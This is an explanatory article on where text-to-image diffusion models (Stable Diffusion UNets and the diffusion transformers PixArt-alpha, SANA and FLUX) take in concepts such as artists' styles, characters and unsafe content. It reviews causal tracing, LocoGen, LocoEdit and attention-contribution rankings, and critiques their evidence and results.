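# Locating artists, objects and unsafe content in the blocks of diffusion transformers

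## How image generators use a prompt, and where concepts were located in UNets

Text-to-image models turn a written prompt into a picture. Developers train them on large collections of captioned images, so the models can also produce content that some people object to, such as a particular painter's style, a trademarked character, a real person's face or nudity. Developers who want to remove one of these concepts from a finished model, or add a new concept, would like to know which parts to change, because retraining the whole network is expensive and may affect unrelated images. Researchers have therefore tried to localize concepts, which means finding the few layers through which a given style or object enters the picture. They started with Stable Diffusion and related models, which use an older type of network called a UNet, and later studied diffusion transformers such as PixArt-alpha,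 SANA and FLUX.

### From noise to image

A diffusion model learns to make images by learning to clean them. In training, a program mixes a real image $x_0$ with random noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise, and $\alpha_t$ shrinks as the step number $t$ rises, until almost none of the image remains. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy image, the step number and a numerical version $c$ of the caption, and training minimizes the squared error $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)\|^2$ between the true noise and the network's estimate. Generation starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing part of the estimated noise each time. Stable Diffusion does this in a compressed "latent" space, and a decoder turns the last latent into pixels. FLUX uses the same loop but predicts a closely related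 quantity, the velocity along the path from noise to image.

At each step Stable Diffusion makes two estimates, one with the caption and one without, and exaggerates the difference between them by a factor $w$:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) + w\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\big)$$

This technique, classifier-free guidance, keeps the image close to the prompt. The loop runs the same layers dozens of times for each image, so an experimenter who wants to alter a layer has to do it at every step.

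### How the prompt gets in

A text encoder first splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector called an embedding. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use the text encoder from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs to place pictures and matching descriptions near each other in a shared space. For example, the words "a photo of a dog" are placed close to a picture of a dog (*oboro*, 2025).

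The standard metric in this field, the CLIP score, is the similarity between an image's embedding and a text's embedding in the shared space. In the experiments below, it is mostly between 0.2 and 0.3, and successfully removing a concept lowers it by between 0.05 and 0.08. The score doesn't distinguish which part of a caption is missing from the image. With the caption "a house in the style of Van Gogh", it can fall when the image loses either the brushwork or the house.

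Inside the image network, the embeddings act through cross-attention. Each position in the image produces a query vector, and each token of the prompt produces a key and a value. With these stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and $d$ the length of a key, the layer computes

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Cross-attention compares the query at each image position with the keys of all text tokens, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the tokens' values. The text therefore affects the image through two matrices in each layer, $W_K$ and $W_V$, which produce the keys and values. Self-attention uses the same formula, but its queries, keys and values all come from the image.

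A UNet combines such layers with convolutions. Its "down" blocks shrink the latent, a "mid" block processes it, and "up" blocks enlarge it again. By the usual count, the UNet in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 70 layers, of which 16 are cross-attention layers and the rest are convolutional (ResNet), self-attention or feed-forward layers. All 16 cross-attention layers receive the same text embeddings directly from the encoder.

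A diffusion transformer (DiT) cuts the latent into patches, treats each patch as a token and sends the tokens through a stack of similar blocks instead of using convolutions. According to *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025), each block in PixArt-alpha follows self-attention with a cross-attention layer, which takes its queries from the self-attention output and its keys and values from the text embeddings. The embeddings come from T5, a language model trained only on text. SANA also uses cross-attention, but its text encoder is a different language model, Gemma. Both models resemble a UNet in that every block receives the same text embeddings, which the image never alters.

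Most current leading models are instead multimodal diffusion transformers (MMDiTs), according to *TIDE* (2026). In these models, text tokens and image tokens form a single sequence and attend to each other in one joint operation. FLUX.1 is an MMDiT with 19 double-stream blocks followed by 38 single-stream blocks, as *DifFRACT* (2026) describes. A double-stream block has separate weights for text and image tokens, which interact only in the joint attention. A single-stream block joins them and processes both with the same weights.

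FLUX receives the prompt in two forms. Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026) explain in *SHIFT* that T5 supplies one vector per token, while CLIP supplies a single pooled vector for the whole prompt. The model combines the pooled vector with the step number and uses the result to scale and gate the computation inside its blocks. A painter's name can therefore influence the image through both the token vectors and the pooled vector. Joint attention adds a complication that methods for UNets did not have to handle. The text vectors change from block to block and pick up information from the image, so by the middle of the stack an experimenter has no unaltered copy of the prompt to swap.

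### Causal tracing in Stable Diffusion

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted causal tracing, a technique from research on language models, to Stable Diffusion 1.4. The technique uses three runs of the same prompt, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh". The clean run generates the image as usual. The corrupted run adds Gaussian noise to the word embeddings of "Van Gogh", and the style disappears. The restored run repeats the corrupted one but uses one layer's activations from the clean run at every denoising step. If the style returns, that layer counts as a causal state for it.

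The team did this for objects (168 captions, from 24 objects in 7 places), styles (560), colors (560) and actions (56). They left out viewpoint and the number of objects because Stable Diffusion often got those wrong even without interference. To decide when content had returned, people first looked at restored images for ten prompts per attribute and marked the faithful ones. The lowest average CLIP score among the layers they accepted became the cutoff for the full set.

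The causal states in the UNet were scattered, with more in the up blocks than elsewhere, and their locations differed by attribute. Restoring the first self-attention layer brought back style but not objects, colors or actions. Restoring one ResNet layer in the down blocks brought back objects. Text enters this network only through the cross-attention layers, but restoring them mostly brought back nothing. An exception was the one in the mid block, which brought back actions. Basu and colleagues also replaced the entire caption with noise at every cross-attention layer after the restored layer, and restoring the ResNet layer still brought back the object. By that depth, the image features evidently held enough information to draw the object without further input from the caption.

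The text encoder gave a very different result. CLIP's encoder has 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer and a feed-forward layer. Of these 24 layers, only the first self-attention layer restored the content, at the last token of the subject (for Van Gogh, the end of the name). This held for all four attributes, and again for the larger CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion 2.1. This result doesn't necessarily mean that CLIP "stores" Van Gogh there, because a repair in the first layer has eleven further blocks in which to take effect, while a repair near the end has almost none. But the layer is a convenient place to edit the model, since every later layer builds on its output.

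### Diff-QuickFix

The editing method that follows from this result, Diff-QuickFix, changes one matrix. The first self-attention layer ends with an output projection, $W_{out}$. For each concept the method takes a pair of captions: one that names the concept, and one that the model should treat it as, for instance a caption for a plain painting in place of Van Gogh. Let $k_i$ be the vector that reaches the projection at the last subject token of the first caption, and $v_i$ the output that the original projection $W'_{out}$ gives for the second. The new matrix should send $k_i$ to $v_i$ while staying close to the old one:

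$$\min_{W_{out}} \sum_{i} \|W_{out}k_i - v_i\|^2 + \lambda\,\|W_{out} - W'_{out}\|^2$$

This is ordinary regularized least squares, so no gradient descent is necessary. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer in one step:

$$W_{out} = \Big(\lambda W'_{out} + \sum_i v_i k_i^\top\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i k_i k_i^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

A large $\lambda$ leaves the matrix almost unchanged, while a small one enforces the new mapping but risks side effects. The computation takes less than a second, about a thousand times faster than the fine-tuning methods of the time, and the CLIP scores are comparable.

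To check that the location mattered, Basu and colleagues applied the same edit to the encoder's other self-attention layers, numbers 1 to 11. It failed in all of them. CLIP scores for the unwanted concept stayed high, and the images looked like those of the unedited model. Edits to layer 0 worked on styles, characters (R2D2 turned into a generic robot) and outdated facts. For captions about the US president, the CLIP score against the old answer fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and the score against the new one rose from 0.22 to 0.29. Removing fifty artists' styles at once lowered the average score against the artists' names from 0.29 to 0.21. Researchers later tried Diff-QuickFix on FLUX.

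The edit only stops the text encoder from passing on a concept when the prompt words it in a particular way, and the UNet can still generate it. A model edited to remove "Van Gogh" still produced his style for the prompt "Starry Night painting", which doesn't contain his name. After an edit that turned the Eiffel Tower into the Taj Mahal, the tower still appeared in views of Paris.

### LocoGen

The single location in the text encoder was specific to early Stable Diffusion models. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) repeated the tracing on newer models. They found no unique causal state in the text encoders of SD-XL, a larger Stable Diffusion model with two CLIP-type encoders, or DeepFloyd, which uses T5. About 5% of SD-XL's UNet layers were causal, and no layer stood out in DeepFloyd's UNet. They concluded that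 the unique state arises only when a model uses one CLIP encoder alone.

Their replacement, LocoGen, changes the text input to the cross-attention layers. Most layers receive the embedding of the original prompt, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", while a small group receives the embedding of a neutral prompt, "a house in the style of painting". If the resulting image has no trace of Van Gogh, the small group controls the style.

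LocoGen tests only runs of $m$ adjacent layers, because testing every possible group would take far too long. SD-XL's 70 cross-attention layers form 54,740 groups of three, but only 68 runs of three adjacent layers. For each run, LocoGen generates images for a set of prompts and averages their CLIP scores. For styles and objects, it compares the images with the original prompt and picks the run with the lowest score. For facts, it compares them with the updated prompt and picks the run with the highest score. The search gradually increases $m$ until a run passes a preset threshold.

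| Model | Style from layer | Objects from layer | Facts from layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| OpenJourney | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SD-XL | 45 | 15 | 45 |

Two layers were enough in Stable Diffusion 1.5. SD-XL required three for style and five for objects. For facts in SD-XL, the paper gives three layers in its text but five in a figure caption. The locations were the same in OpenJourney as in Stable Diffusion 1.5, even though OpenJourney is that model with further training on images from another generator, Midjourney. The paper therefore suggests that architecture may matter more here than training data.

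A CLIP score might reflect a change other than the intended one, so Basu and colleagues also showed people 132 pairs of images, each with one ordinary generation and one made with the intervention. The viewers confirmed that the attribute had changed in 92.58% of cases. This supports the claim that these layers have the effect, but other layers may have it too, since the search never tried groups of non-adjacent layers.

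For style, Basu and colleagues modified individual neurons inside the located layers. Their conference poster shows that modifying 50 or 100 neurons during generation, without retraining, weakened the styles of Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso. Modifying more neurons removed more of the style but also damaged the image, presumably because the same neurons affect other attributes.

DeepFloyd was again an exception, because the controlling layers LocoGen found in it depended on the prompt. They differed between a Monet ocean and a Van Gogh garden, although both are style prompts, and between prompts about the British monarch and the US president. In such a model, the layers found for one artist's style can't be used for every artist.

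### Why the two methods disagree about cross-attention

Causal tracing suggested in 2023 that cross-attention layers hardly matter in Stable Diffusion, but LocoGen found in 2024 that two of them control an artist's style. Both results can be right because the experiments test different things. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to this family of methods, distinguishes two kinds of experiment. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run shows which activations are sufficient to restore a behavior, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run shows which are necessary to keep it. Causal tracing is the first kind. LocoGen is close to the second, but it changes the prompt instead of copying activations.

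If a style appears only when two neighboring cross-attention layers both receive the artist's name, causal tracing misses both layers. Restoring one of them in a corrupted run does not bring the style back, because the other still receives noise. Withholding the name from both in a clean run does remove the style. If either layer can produce the style alone, restoring one brings it back, but withholding the name from only one changes nothing. LocoGen partly addresses this second problem by testing longer sequences of consecutive layers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, lists redundant circuits among the reasons restoration can mislead and recommends combining it with ablation, the removal of a component's contribution.

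The amount of information copied probably matters as well. A ResNet layer's activations hold much of what the network has computed up to that depth, including what earlier cross-attention layers contributed, while a cross-attention layer's output is one increment among many. It is therefore not very surprising that copying ResNet activations restores an object and copying cross-attention outputs usually does not.

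The two teams also corrupted the prompt differently, using random noise in 2023 and another sensible prompt in 2024. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that this choice can change the conclusions, and gives tentative evidence that some corruptions put a model into internal states unlike those that occur in training. It recommends replacing tokens with other tokens. Its experiments used language models of up to 6 billion parameters, so the recommendation applies to image generators only by analogy, but it favors LocoGen's procedure. Necessity is also the more useful property for removing a concept, because if a picture loses its Van Gogh style whenever two layers receive a neutral prompt, permanently changing those layers should have the same effect. However, LocoGen cannot show which self-attention and ResNet layers turn the name into brushstrokes,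 because it never intervenes on them.

### LocoEdit and the T5 encoder

LocoEdit makes the change permanent. In each located layer it adjusts the key and value matrices so that the embedding of the original prompt produces what the neutral prompt used to produce. With $W_0$ for the old matrix,

$$\min_{W} \|W x_{\text{orig}} - W_0 x_{\text{target}}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|W - W_0\|^2$$

This is the same least-squares problem as in Diff-QuickFix, but solved in the UNet, and it also has a closed-form solution. Basu and colleagues used it on the Stable Diffusion versions, OpenJourney and SD-XL to remove the styles of Van Gogh and Monet, change how the models depict Snoopy, and update whom they depict as the British monarch.

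In DeepFloyd the edit failed, even at layers where LocoGen's temporary exchange of prompts had worked, probably because of its text encoder, T5. CLIP's encoder is causal, so each token takes in information only from the tokens before it. In "a house in the style of Van Gogh", changing the artist changes only the embeddings from the name onward, which gives a linear correction a compact and fairly stable target. T5's encoder is bidirectional, so "Van Gogh" also affects the embedding of "house", in a way that varies with the rest of the sentence. One small adjustment to a matrix cannot redirect all of these vectors for all prompts, whereas LocoGen's exchange replaces the complete set of embeddings. PixArt-alpha and FLUX both take their token embeddings from T5.

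## How the blocks that carry a concept are found in a diffusion transformer

LocoGen finds its layers by withholding a name from one run of neighboring layers at a time and comparing the resulting images. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (Zarei, Basu and colleagues, 2025) replaces most of this search by measuring how much the words for a concept add to the image in each block of a diffusion transformer, then ranking the blocks by that amount. To check the ranking, the researchers withhold the words from the highest-ranked blocks and see whether the concept disappears. The same ranking method works for PixArt-alpha, SANA and FLUX, although the check differs in FLUX.

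### The LocK prompts

The team built LocK, a dataset of prompts covering 1,108 artists, 50 items of unsafe content, 40 animals, 31 copyrighted characters, 30 celebrities and 20 places. Artists make up 87% of these targets, so averages for the other categories are based on far fewer examples.

Each target has a set of prompts that name it, written by hand or by a language model, and each prompt has a neutral counterpart. For a prompt about Batman, the neutral version replaces the name with "a character" and leaves the rest unchanged, because a later check compares images made with and without the name. If the neutral prompt also moved the scene from a street to a forest, the image would change for reasons unrelated to Batman.

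### Attention contribution

A transformer block runs several attention computations side by side, called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. An output projection then combines their results. Apart from a constant bias, the vector that the attention layer produces for image token $i$ is a sum over all the tokens $j$ that it attends to:

$$o_i = \sum_j \sum_h \text{attn}_{ij}^h \, v_j^h \, W_o^h$$

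Here $\text{attn}_{ij}^h$ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that head $h$ gives to token $j$ at image position $i$. The vector $v_j^h$ is that token's value in head $h$, and $W_o^h$ is the part of the output projection that belongs to the head. It converts the head's result to the width of an image token. Because the layer simply adds these terms, the part due to one prompt token can be separated from the rest. Its length is the attention contribution:

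$$\text{cont}_{ij} = \Big\| \sum_h \text{attn}_{ij}^h \, v_j^h \, W_o^h \Big\|$$

Attention weights alone would be easier to record, but they can mislead. Suppose two blocks each have one head and an output projection that leaves vectors unchanged. In block A, an image token gives the word "Batman" a weight of 0.6, and the word's value vector is (0.3, 0.4), of length 0.5, so the contribution is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. In block B, the weight is only 0.1, but the value vector is (3, 4), of length 5, so the contribution is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. A ranking by attention weight would put block A far ahead, although block B adds more to the image. This can happen because the weights in each head must add up to one, so some token gets a high weight even when the head contributes little.

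Each value of $\text{cont}_{ij}$ describes one image position in one picture. To score a whole block, Zarei and colleagues average these values over the image tokens, over the prompts for the target, and over several random seeds, each of which starts the generation from different noise. If the target's name has several tokens, all of them count. Averaging over prompts and seeds makes the score depend less on where the subject appears in any one picture. The top-K blocks are the K blocks with the highest scores.

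The score counts only the information a block takes from the target's own tokens. T5 also encodes some information about Van Gogh in the vector for "house", and the score leaves out any style information a block takes from that vector. In FLUX, joint attention mixes the text vectors further in every block, so this problem probably grows with depth.

The ranking also gives each block a single score for all denoising steps, although timing can matter a great deal. Konovalova and colleagues suppressed Snoopy in FLUX.1 schnell, which needs only four steps, by shifting the text vectors away from the character. Without intervention, the CLIP score for Snoopy was 28.0 (the usual score multiplied by 100). Shifting the vectors in the first two steps lowered it to 18.8, almost the same as the 18.7 from shifting them in all four. Shifting them only in the last two left it at 26.5. A block that attends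 strongly to a name late in the process may therefore have little influence on whether the character appears.

### Leaving out the output projection

In an update to the GitHub repository for *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei reports that a simpler score, which multiplies attention weights by values and leaves out $W_o$, gives a stronger localization signal. The update contains no figures or explanation.

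One possible reason, which the authors do not propose, is that the outputs of different heads can cancel. Suppose a block has two heads, and the weighted value of "Batman" is (2, 0) in each. The output projection leaves the first head's vector unchanged and reverses the sign of the second's. The sum is (2, 0) + (−2, 0) = (0, 0), so the original score is zero. Without the projection, the score is about 2.8 if the program concatenates the two vectors before measuring their length, and 4 if it adds them. The simpler score therefore still reflects the attention that both heads give to the name.

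Zero is still the correct value for what the name adds to that image token in that block. If the simpler score finds better blocks, how strongly a block reads a word may be a better guide than how much the word changes the image there. Differences in scale could also contribute, because the original formula gives a high score to a block whose output projection has large entries, even if later computation makes little use of the result. Neither version exactly measures what reaches the image in FLUX, which multiplies the output of attention by a gate before adding it to the image tokens.

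### Withholding the concept

A block with a high contribution brings in a lot of information from the target's name, but the image might look the same without that information. Zarei and colleagues therefore test the top-K blocks by prompt intervention. They generate an image from the original prompt but give only those K blocks the neutral prompt. If the image shows an ordinary character even though the rest of the network still receives "the Batman", the K blocks were necessary for Batman to appear.

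The swap is simple in PixArt-alpha because the program only has to encode both prompts once and pass the neutral one to the cross-attention layers of the chosen blocks. Basu and colleagues used the same intervention in LocoGen, but on UNet layers instead of transformer blocks. The swap replaces the embeddings of the entire prompt, so it also removes the traces of the name that T5 leaves in the embeddings of other words. This makes the test broader than the ranking, which used only the name's own tokens. The repository has a single script for PixArt-alpha and SANA.

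FLUX needs a different procedure because a fresh embedding of the neutral prompt would not resemble the input a middle block normally receives. On their project page, *Localizing Knowledge in DiTs*, Zarei and colleagues describe running two generations, one with the original prompt and one with the neutral prompt. Whenever the first run reaches a chosen block, the program replaces the text vectors entering that block with those from the same block in the second run. The block then receives text vectors that have passed through the right number of earlier blocks. However, these vectors have also interacted with the second run's image, so they may bring in a few details from it.

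The description doesn't say whether the original text vectors are restored after a chosen block. FLUX passes its text vectors from block to block, so neutral vectors inserted at block 10 also affect the text vectors that enter block 11 unless the program restores the originals there. Without that restoration, a swap in one early block could keep much of the information about the name from reaching later blocks, making the early block look more important than it is.

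### The pooled vector in FLUX

Zarei and colleagues mention only the text branch when they describe the swap, so it is unclear which prompt they used for FLUX's other text input, the pooled CLIP vector. If they used the original prompt, Batman's name still reached every block, including those that were not supposed to receive it.

Such a leak could be large for short prompts. In *Rethinking Global Text Conditioning in Diffusion Transformers*, Starodubcev, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026) tested FLUX.1 schnell on 1,000 prompts of 10 tokens and 1,000 of 77 tokens, removing one text route at a time. The CLIP scores are again multiplied by 100.

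| Text input | Short prompts | Long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Both routes | 30.1 | 33.1 |
| Without the pooled CLIP vector | 29.0 | 32.8 |
| Without the T5 tokens | 28.9 | 30.7 |

For short prompts, about the length of "A house in the style of Van Gogh", the score falls by about the same amount whether the T5 tokens or the pooled vector is removed. With only the pooled vector, the model still produces images that match the prompt fairly well by this measure. But ImageReward, a second metric that predicts human preferences, falls from 6.2 to 1.5 without T5 and only to 4.5 without the pooled vector.

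When Konovalova and colleagues shifted only the pooled vector away from Snoopy, Snoopy's CLIP score fell from 28.01 to 26.51, while the scores for Mickey Mouse, SpongeBob and three other subjects hardly moved. The vector therefore carries some information about Snoopy, but the T5 tokens can supply most of what is missing. Together, the two studies suggest that the routes overlap. Removing the pooled vector has a limited effect when the tokens name the target, but the vector may still supply a target that the tokens don't name.

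Leaving the original pooled vector in place would make the top-K blocks in FLUX look less important than they are, because some of the concept would remain after the intervention. Using the neutral prompt's pooled vector throughout the network would make them look more important than they are, because blocks outside the top K would also lose the name. The cleanest test would swap the vector only in the top-K blocks. PixArt-alpha and SANA don't have this problem.

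### Deciding whether the concept is gone

Zarei and colleagues use three automatic measures, including the CLIP score and one based on LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images in words. LLaVA can judge whether the target is still recognizable, which is closer to what a person would want to know. But it can't be relied on to detect the disappearance of a target that was rare in its training data, such as a minor painter's work.

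For artists, another measure is the CSD score, which comes from a model called Contrastive Style Descriptors. The model compares images by artistic style, so paintings of a harbor and a field can score as similar if their brushwork and colors match. This makes it better suited than CLIP to testing whether the style disappears while the subject stays.

The repository also contains scripts for generating two kinds of comparison image, one with the original prompt in every block and one with the neutral prompt in every block. The fully neutral images serve as a baseline because similarity scores don't fall to zero when a concept is absent. For example, a picture of an ordinary house still has some similarity to "a house in the style of Van Gogh". An intervention on K blocks has had its full effect once its scores reach the level of the fully neutral images.

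### Comparison with a search

The ranking is useful only if it picks blocks that matter about as much as those a direct search would find. PixArt-alpha has 28 blocks, which can form 376,740 different sets of six. As in LocoGen, the team limited the search to windows of adjacent blocks. They tried 28 windows of six blocks, withheld the target from each, and compared the best window with the six blocks that had the highest attention contributions. (A stack of 28 has only 23 complete windows of six, so some of the windows presumably wrapped around from the last block to the first or were cut short.)

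| Blocks given the neutral prompt | CLIP score | CSD score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2255 | 0.8481 |
| Best window of six | 0.2023 | 0.7669 |
| Six blocks with the highest contribution | 0.2061 | 0.7781 |

Lower scores mean that more of the target has been removed. The ranking achieved 84% of the best window's reduction in CLIP score and 86% of its reduction in CSD score, and it was about 28 times faster. Its speed advantage grows if the experimenter tries several values of K, because one ranking works for all of them, while the search must be rerun for each window size.

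The search's slight advantage is unsurprising, because it selects a window by the same outcome that the table reports, while the ranking doesn't take the effect of withholding into account. But the ranking could include blocks from anywhere in the stack, and it still did worse than a window of adjacent blocks. This means that the six highest-scoring blocks are not the six most important ones, at least as a group. The reason may be that blocks overlap in what they add. If two high-ranking blocks add much the same information about a style, withholding it from both may have less effect than withholding it from one of them and from a lower-ranked block that adds something different. The score can't detect this overlap because it rates each block separately. The best window isn't necessarily the best possible set either, since the search skipped nearly all combinations of non-adjacent blocks.

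### How many blocks to choose

Zarei and colleagues acknowledge that their method ranks the blocks but doesn't determine how many of them a concept needs. The user of their script sets this number, K. The contributions don't provide a natural cutoff, because a block with a small contribution may be enough to keep a character recognizable once the larger contributions are gone. A user could adapt LocoGen's stopping rule to the ranking by adding one block at a time and generating new images until LLaVA no longer recognizes the target. That would require a set of images for each value of K, and the user would still have to choose the threshold.

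## How concentrated artists, characters, animals and unsafe content are

Zarei and colleagues rank the blocks using 10 or 20 prompts per concept, then withhold the concept from the top K blocks on another 20 to 30 prompts. The ranking doesn't determine K, so they increase it step by step and record how quickly the concept disappears. A concept is concentrated if it disappears at a small K and diffuse if it survives until K is large.

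### Differences between models

One set of heatmaps in the paper shows how often each block appears in the top 40% for a target. The selections cluster in a narrow set of blocks in SANA and spread more widely in PixArt-alpha, where some blocks still recur.

Each target adds its top 40% of blocks to these heatmaps, about 11 of 28 in PixArt-alpha and 23 of 57 in FLUX, even if most of its attention contribution comes from two of them. The heatmaps therefore don't show that a concept needs only a few blocks. Random selection would include each block 40% of the time, so a block that stands out is one that many targets share. In SANA, much the same blocks probably add Batman and the Eiffel Tower to the image, and these may simply be the blocks that take in the most information from any prompt. Ranking the blocks for an ordinary word such as "street" would test this, as would a comparison with *Stable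 Flow* (2024), an earlier method that picks out the FLUX layers most useful for image editing. If Batman's top blocks are the same as those layers, little in the ranking is specific to Batman.

The paper lists 10 blocks for SANA, which is probably a mistake. It also says that its plots run up to about half of each model's blocks, and they stop at K = 14 for PixArt-alpha, half of 28, and at K = 10 for SANA, half of 20. Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) also count 20 blocks in SANA in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*.

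### Differences between categories

In FLUX, withholding a copyrighted character's name from two of the 57 blocks noticeably lowers the CLIP score. PixArt-alpha and SANA need more blocks for a similar effect. Characters, places and celebrities in FLUX also fade much faster than animals as K grows, as judged by LLaVA. Zarei and colleagues conclude that knowledge about animals is more diffuse.

The figure of two blocks is less certain than the contrast with animals. If the swapped text vectors carry over into later blocks, a swap in two blocks may affect many more. But this would apply to giraffes as much as to SpongeBob, so it can't easily explain why the categories differ.

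Another explanation is that some subjects are easier to recognize from partial information. A long neck and a patterned coat are enough to identify a giraffe, but a footballer with a slightly wrong face is no longer recognizable as Lionel Messi. Even if the same number of blocks used each name, the giraffe would be recognizable with fewer of them. LLaVA's answers can't distinguish this effect from a real difference in how many blocks use the word.

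The paper plots results for unsafe content in all three models, but its discussion doesn't conclude how concentrated the category is. An average would be hard to interpret because the 50 targets include nudity, corpses and people being beaten. Nudity is a property of one figure, while a beating is an action between two, and causal tracing in Stable Diffusion 1.4 found objects and actions in different layers. A developer who wants to remove nudity would need a separate curve for it and a count of the images that still show it, since the average CLIP score can fall while a few images remain fully explicit.

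### Artists in PixArt-alpha

Zarei and colleagues withheld the artist's name from more and more blocks of PixArt-alpha and counted how many styles remained recognizable by CSD score.

| Blocks given the neutral prompt | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists still recognizable | 156 | 109 | 32 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Four blocks, or one-seventh of the network, were enough for 124 of the 156 artists (about 80%). LocoGen found style in a similar fraction of Stable Diffusion 1.5's cross-attention layers (two of 16). "A few blocks" is a reasonable description for these artists, but it fits Van Gogh less well, since his style required about 12 blocks, or 43% of the network. Picasso's required six to eight.

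The count starts at 156 of LocK's 1,108 artists, presumably because PixArt-alpha doesn't imitate the others well enough to pass the test even with their names in every block. Zarei's evaluation script has a setting for a model-specific list of artists, which fits this explanation. The 80% therefore applies to about one-seventh of the dataset's artists, probably the better-known ones.

These counts depend on a cutoff that the paper describes confusingly. It counts a style as removed once the "CSD distance" between the new images and images made without the style exceeds 0.82. But that distance should shrink as the style disappears, so the rule makes sense only if the number is a similarity. The scores printed for individual artists behave like similarities to the original style, since they fall as K grows and, according to the caption, high values indicate that the style is still there.

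| Artist | K = 0 | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Turrell | 0.836 | 0.754 | 0.744 | 0.733 |
| Patrick Caulfield | 0.901 | 0.779 | 0.765 | 0.734 |
| Pablo Picasso | 0.859 | 0.818 | 0.762 | 0.748 |
| Vincent van Gogh | 0.853 | 0.832 | 0.798 | 0.753 |
| Claude Monet | 0.853 | 0.828 | 0.802 | 0.773 |

With a cutoff of 0.82 on these scores, Picasso's style would be gone after four blocks and Van Gogh's after eight, both fewer than the paper reports. A cutoff between 0.780 and 0.798 would match the reported numbers for all five artists. Either the team used a lower cutoff than it states, or it applied 0.82 to a different score, such as similarity to the style-free images. The number of blocks for each artist is therefore uncertain by several.

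The difference between artists doesn't depend on the cutoff. The first four blocks account for 80% of the fall between K = 0 and K = 14 for Turrell, but only 21% for Van Gogh.

### Do abstract styles need fewer blocks?

Zarei and colleagues suggest that abstract, simple styles sit in fewer blocks than detailed, textured ones. They grouped artists by the number of blocks required and asked GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, whether the groups matched known characteristics of the artists' styles. The pattern comes from its response. Their examples are Turrell and Caulfield (2 to 4 blocks), Picasso and Malevich (6 to 8), and Van Gogh and Monet (12 to 14).

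This is weak evidence. GPT-4o was given the finished groups, and a language model can usually find some theme in a list of painters. The team doesn't report testing it on shuffled lists, which would have shown how readily it finds a theme where none exists. The top group also apparently consists of only Van Gogh and Monet, since the counts above show only two artists still recognizable at K = 10.

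Kazimir Malevich doesn't fit the claim well. His work, such as *Black Square*, is more abstract than that of Caulfield, who painted recognizable rooms and objects in flat color, yet Malevich needs more blocks. Fame could also matter. Captions in the training data mention Van Gogh and Monet far more often than Caulfield, which may have led more blocks to respond to their names. A better test would measure texture in images for all 156 artists and check whether it predicts K after controlling for the number of training captions that mention each artist.

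### Reading a concept and storing it

A high attention contribution shows that a block takes in information about the concept from the prompt, and prompt intervention shows that the finished image depends on the block doing so. Neither result shows that the block's weights store what Batman looks like, although the paper describes the top blocks as places where the model encodes or stores knowledge.

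For example, suppose block 8 uses the name "Van Gogh" to add a signal to the image tokens, and the feed-forward layer in block 15 turns that signal into swirling brushstrokes. Block 8 would rank high, and withholding the name from it would remove the style. Withholding the name from block 15 would change nothing, even though its weights produce the brushstrokes, because the image tokens it receives already contain the signal.

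The difference matters to a developer when something other than a concept's name can trigger it. Retraining block 8 to ignore "Van Gogh" would leave block 15 able to generate his style whenever something else produced the same signal. Diff-QuickFix had the same weakness with "Starry Night". To test whether a block stores a concept, an experimenter would have to leave the name in the prompt and either change the block's weights or replace its feed-forward output with the output from a neutral run.

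The intervention also shows only that the top blocks are necessary, not sufficient. The reverse experiment would give the name to the top K blocks and the neutral prompt to all the others. Zaleska and colleagues did this with single layers. In one SANA example, one cross-attention layer received "a photo of a woman" while all the others received a prompt about a doctor writing notes, and the doctor changed from a man to a woman. This is much easier than drawing Batman from a single layer would be, because a picture of a doctor must show someone and a small change may decide who.

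### Choices that the prompt leaves open

A prompt such as "a photo of a person" doesn't specify a gender, but the picture usually shows one. Because no word in the prompt determines the gender, withholding words can't reveal where in the model it is determined. Zaleska and colleagues therefore used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activations. They generated images from open prompts, used another model to label each image as a man or a woman, and recorded the average activation after every layer at every denoising step. They then trained a logistic regression for each layer and step to predict the label from these activations. The two outcomes are easiest to separate in the layers where the predictions are most accurate.

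In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the probes were generally more accurate after self-attention than after cross-attention, with a peak near the middle of the UNet. To test whether these layers influence the outcome, the team added a vector to their activations during generation:

$$H' = H + \alpha s$$

Here $s$ is the direction that best separates the two labels according to the probe, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the push. For gender, pushing four self-attention layers toward "man" or "woman" at random reduced the Fairness Discrepancy from 0.564 to 0.087. This metric is the distance between the proportions in the generated images and the desired proportions. If the goal is an even split, the two values correspond to about 90:10 and 56:44. DiffLens, an earlier method, did slightly better, with 0.046.

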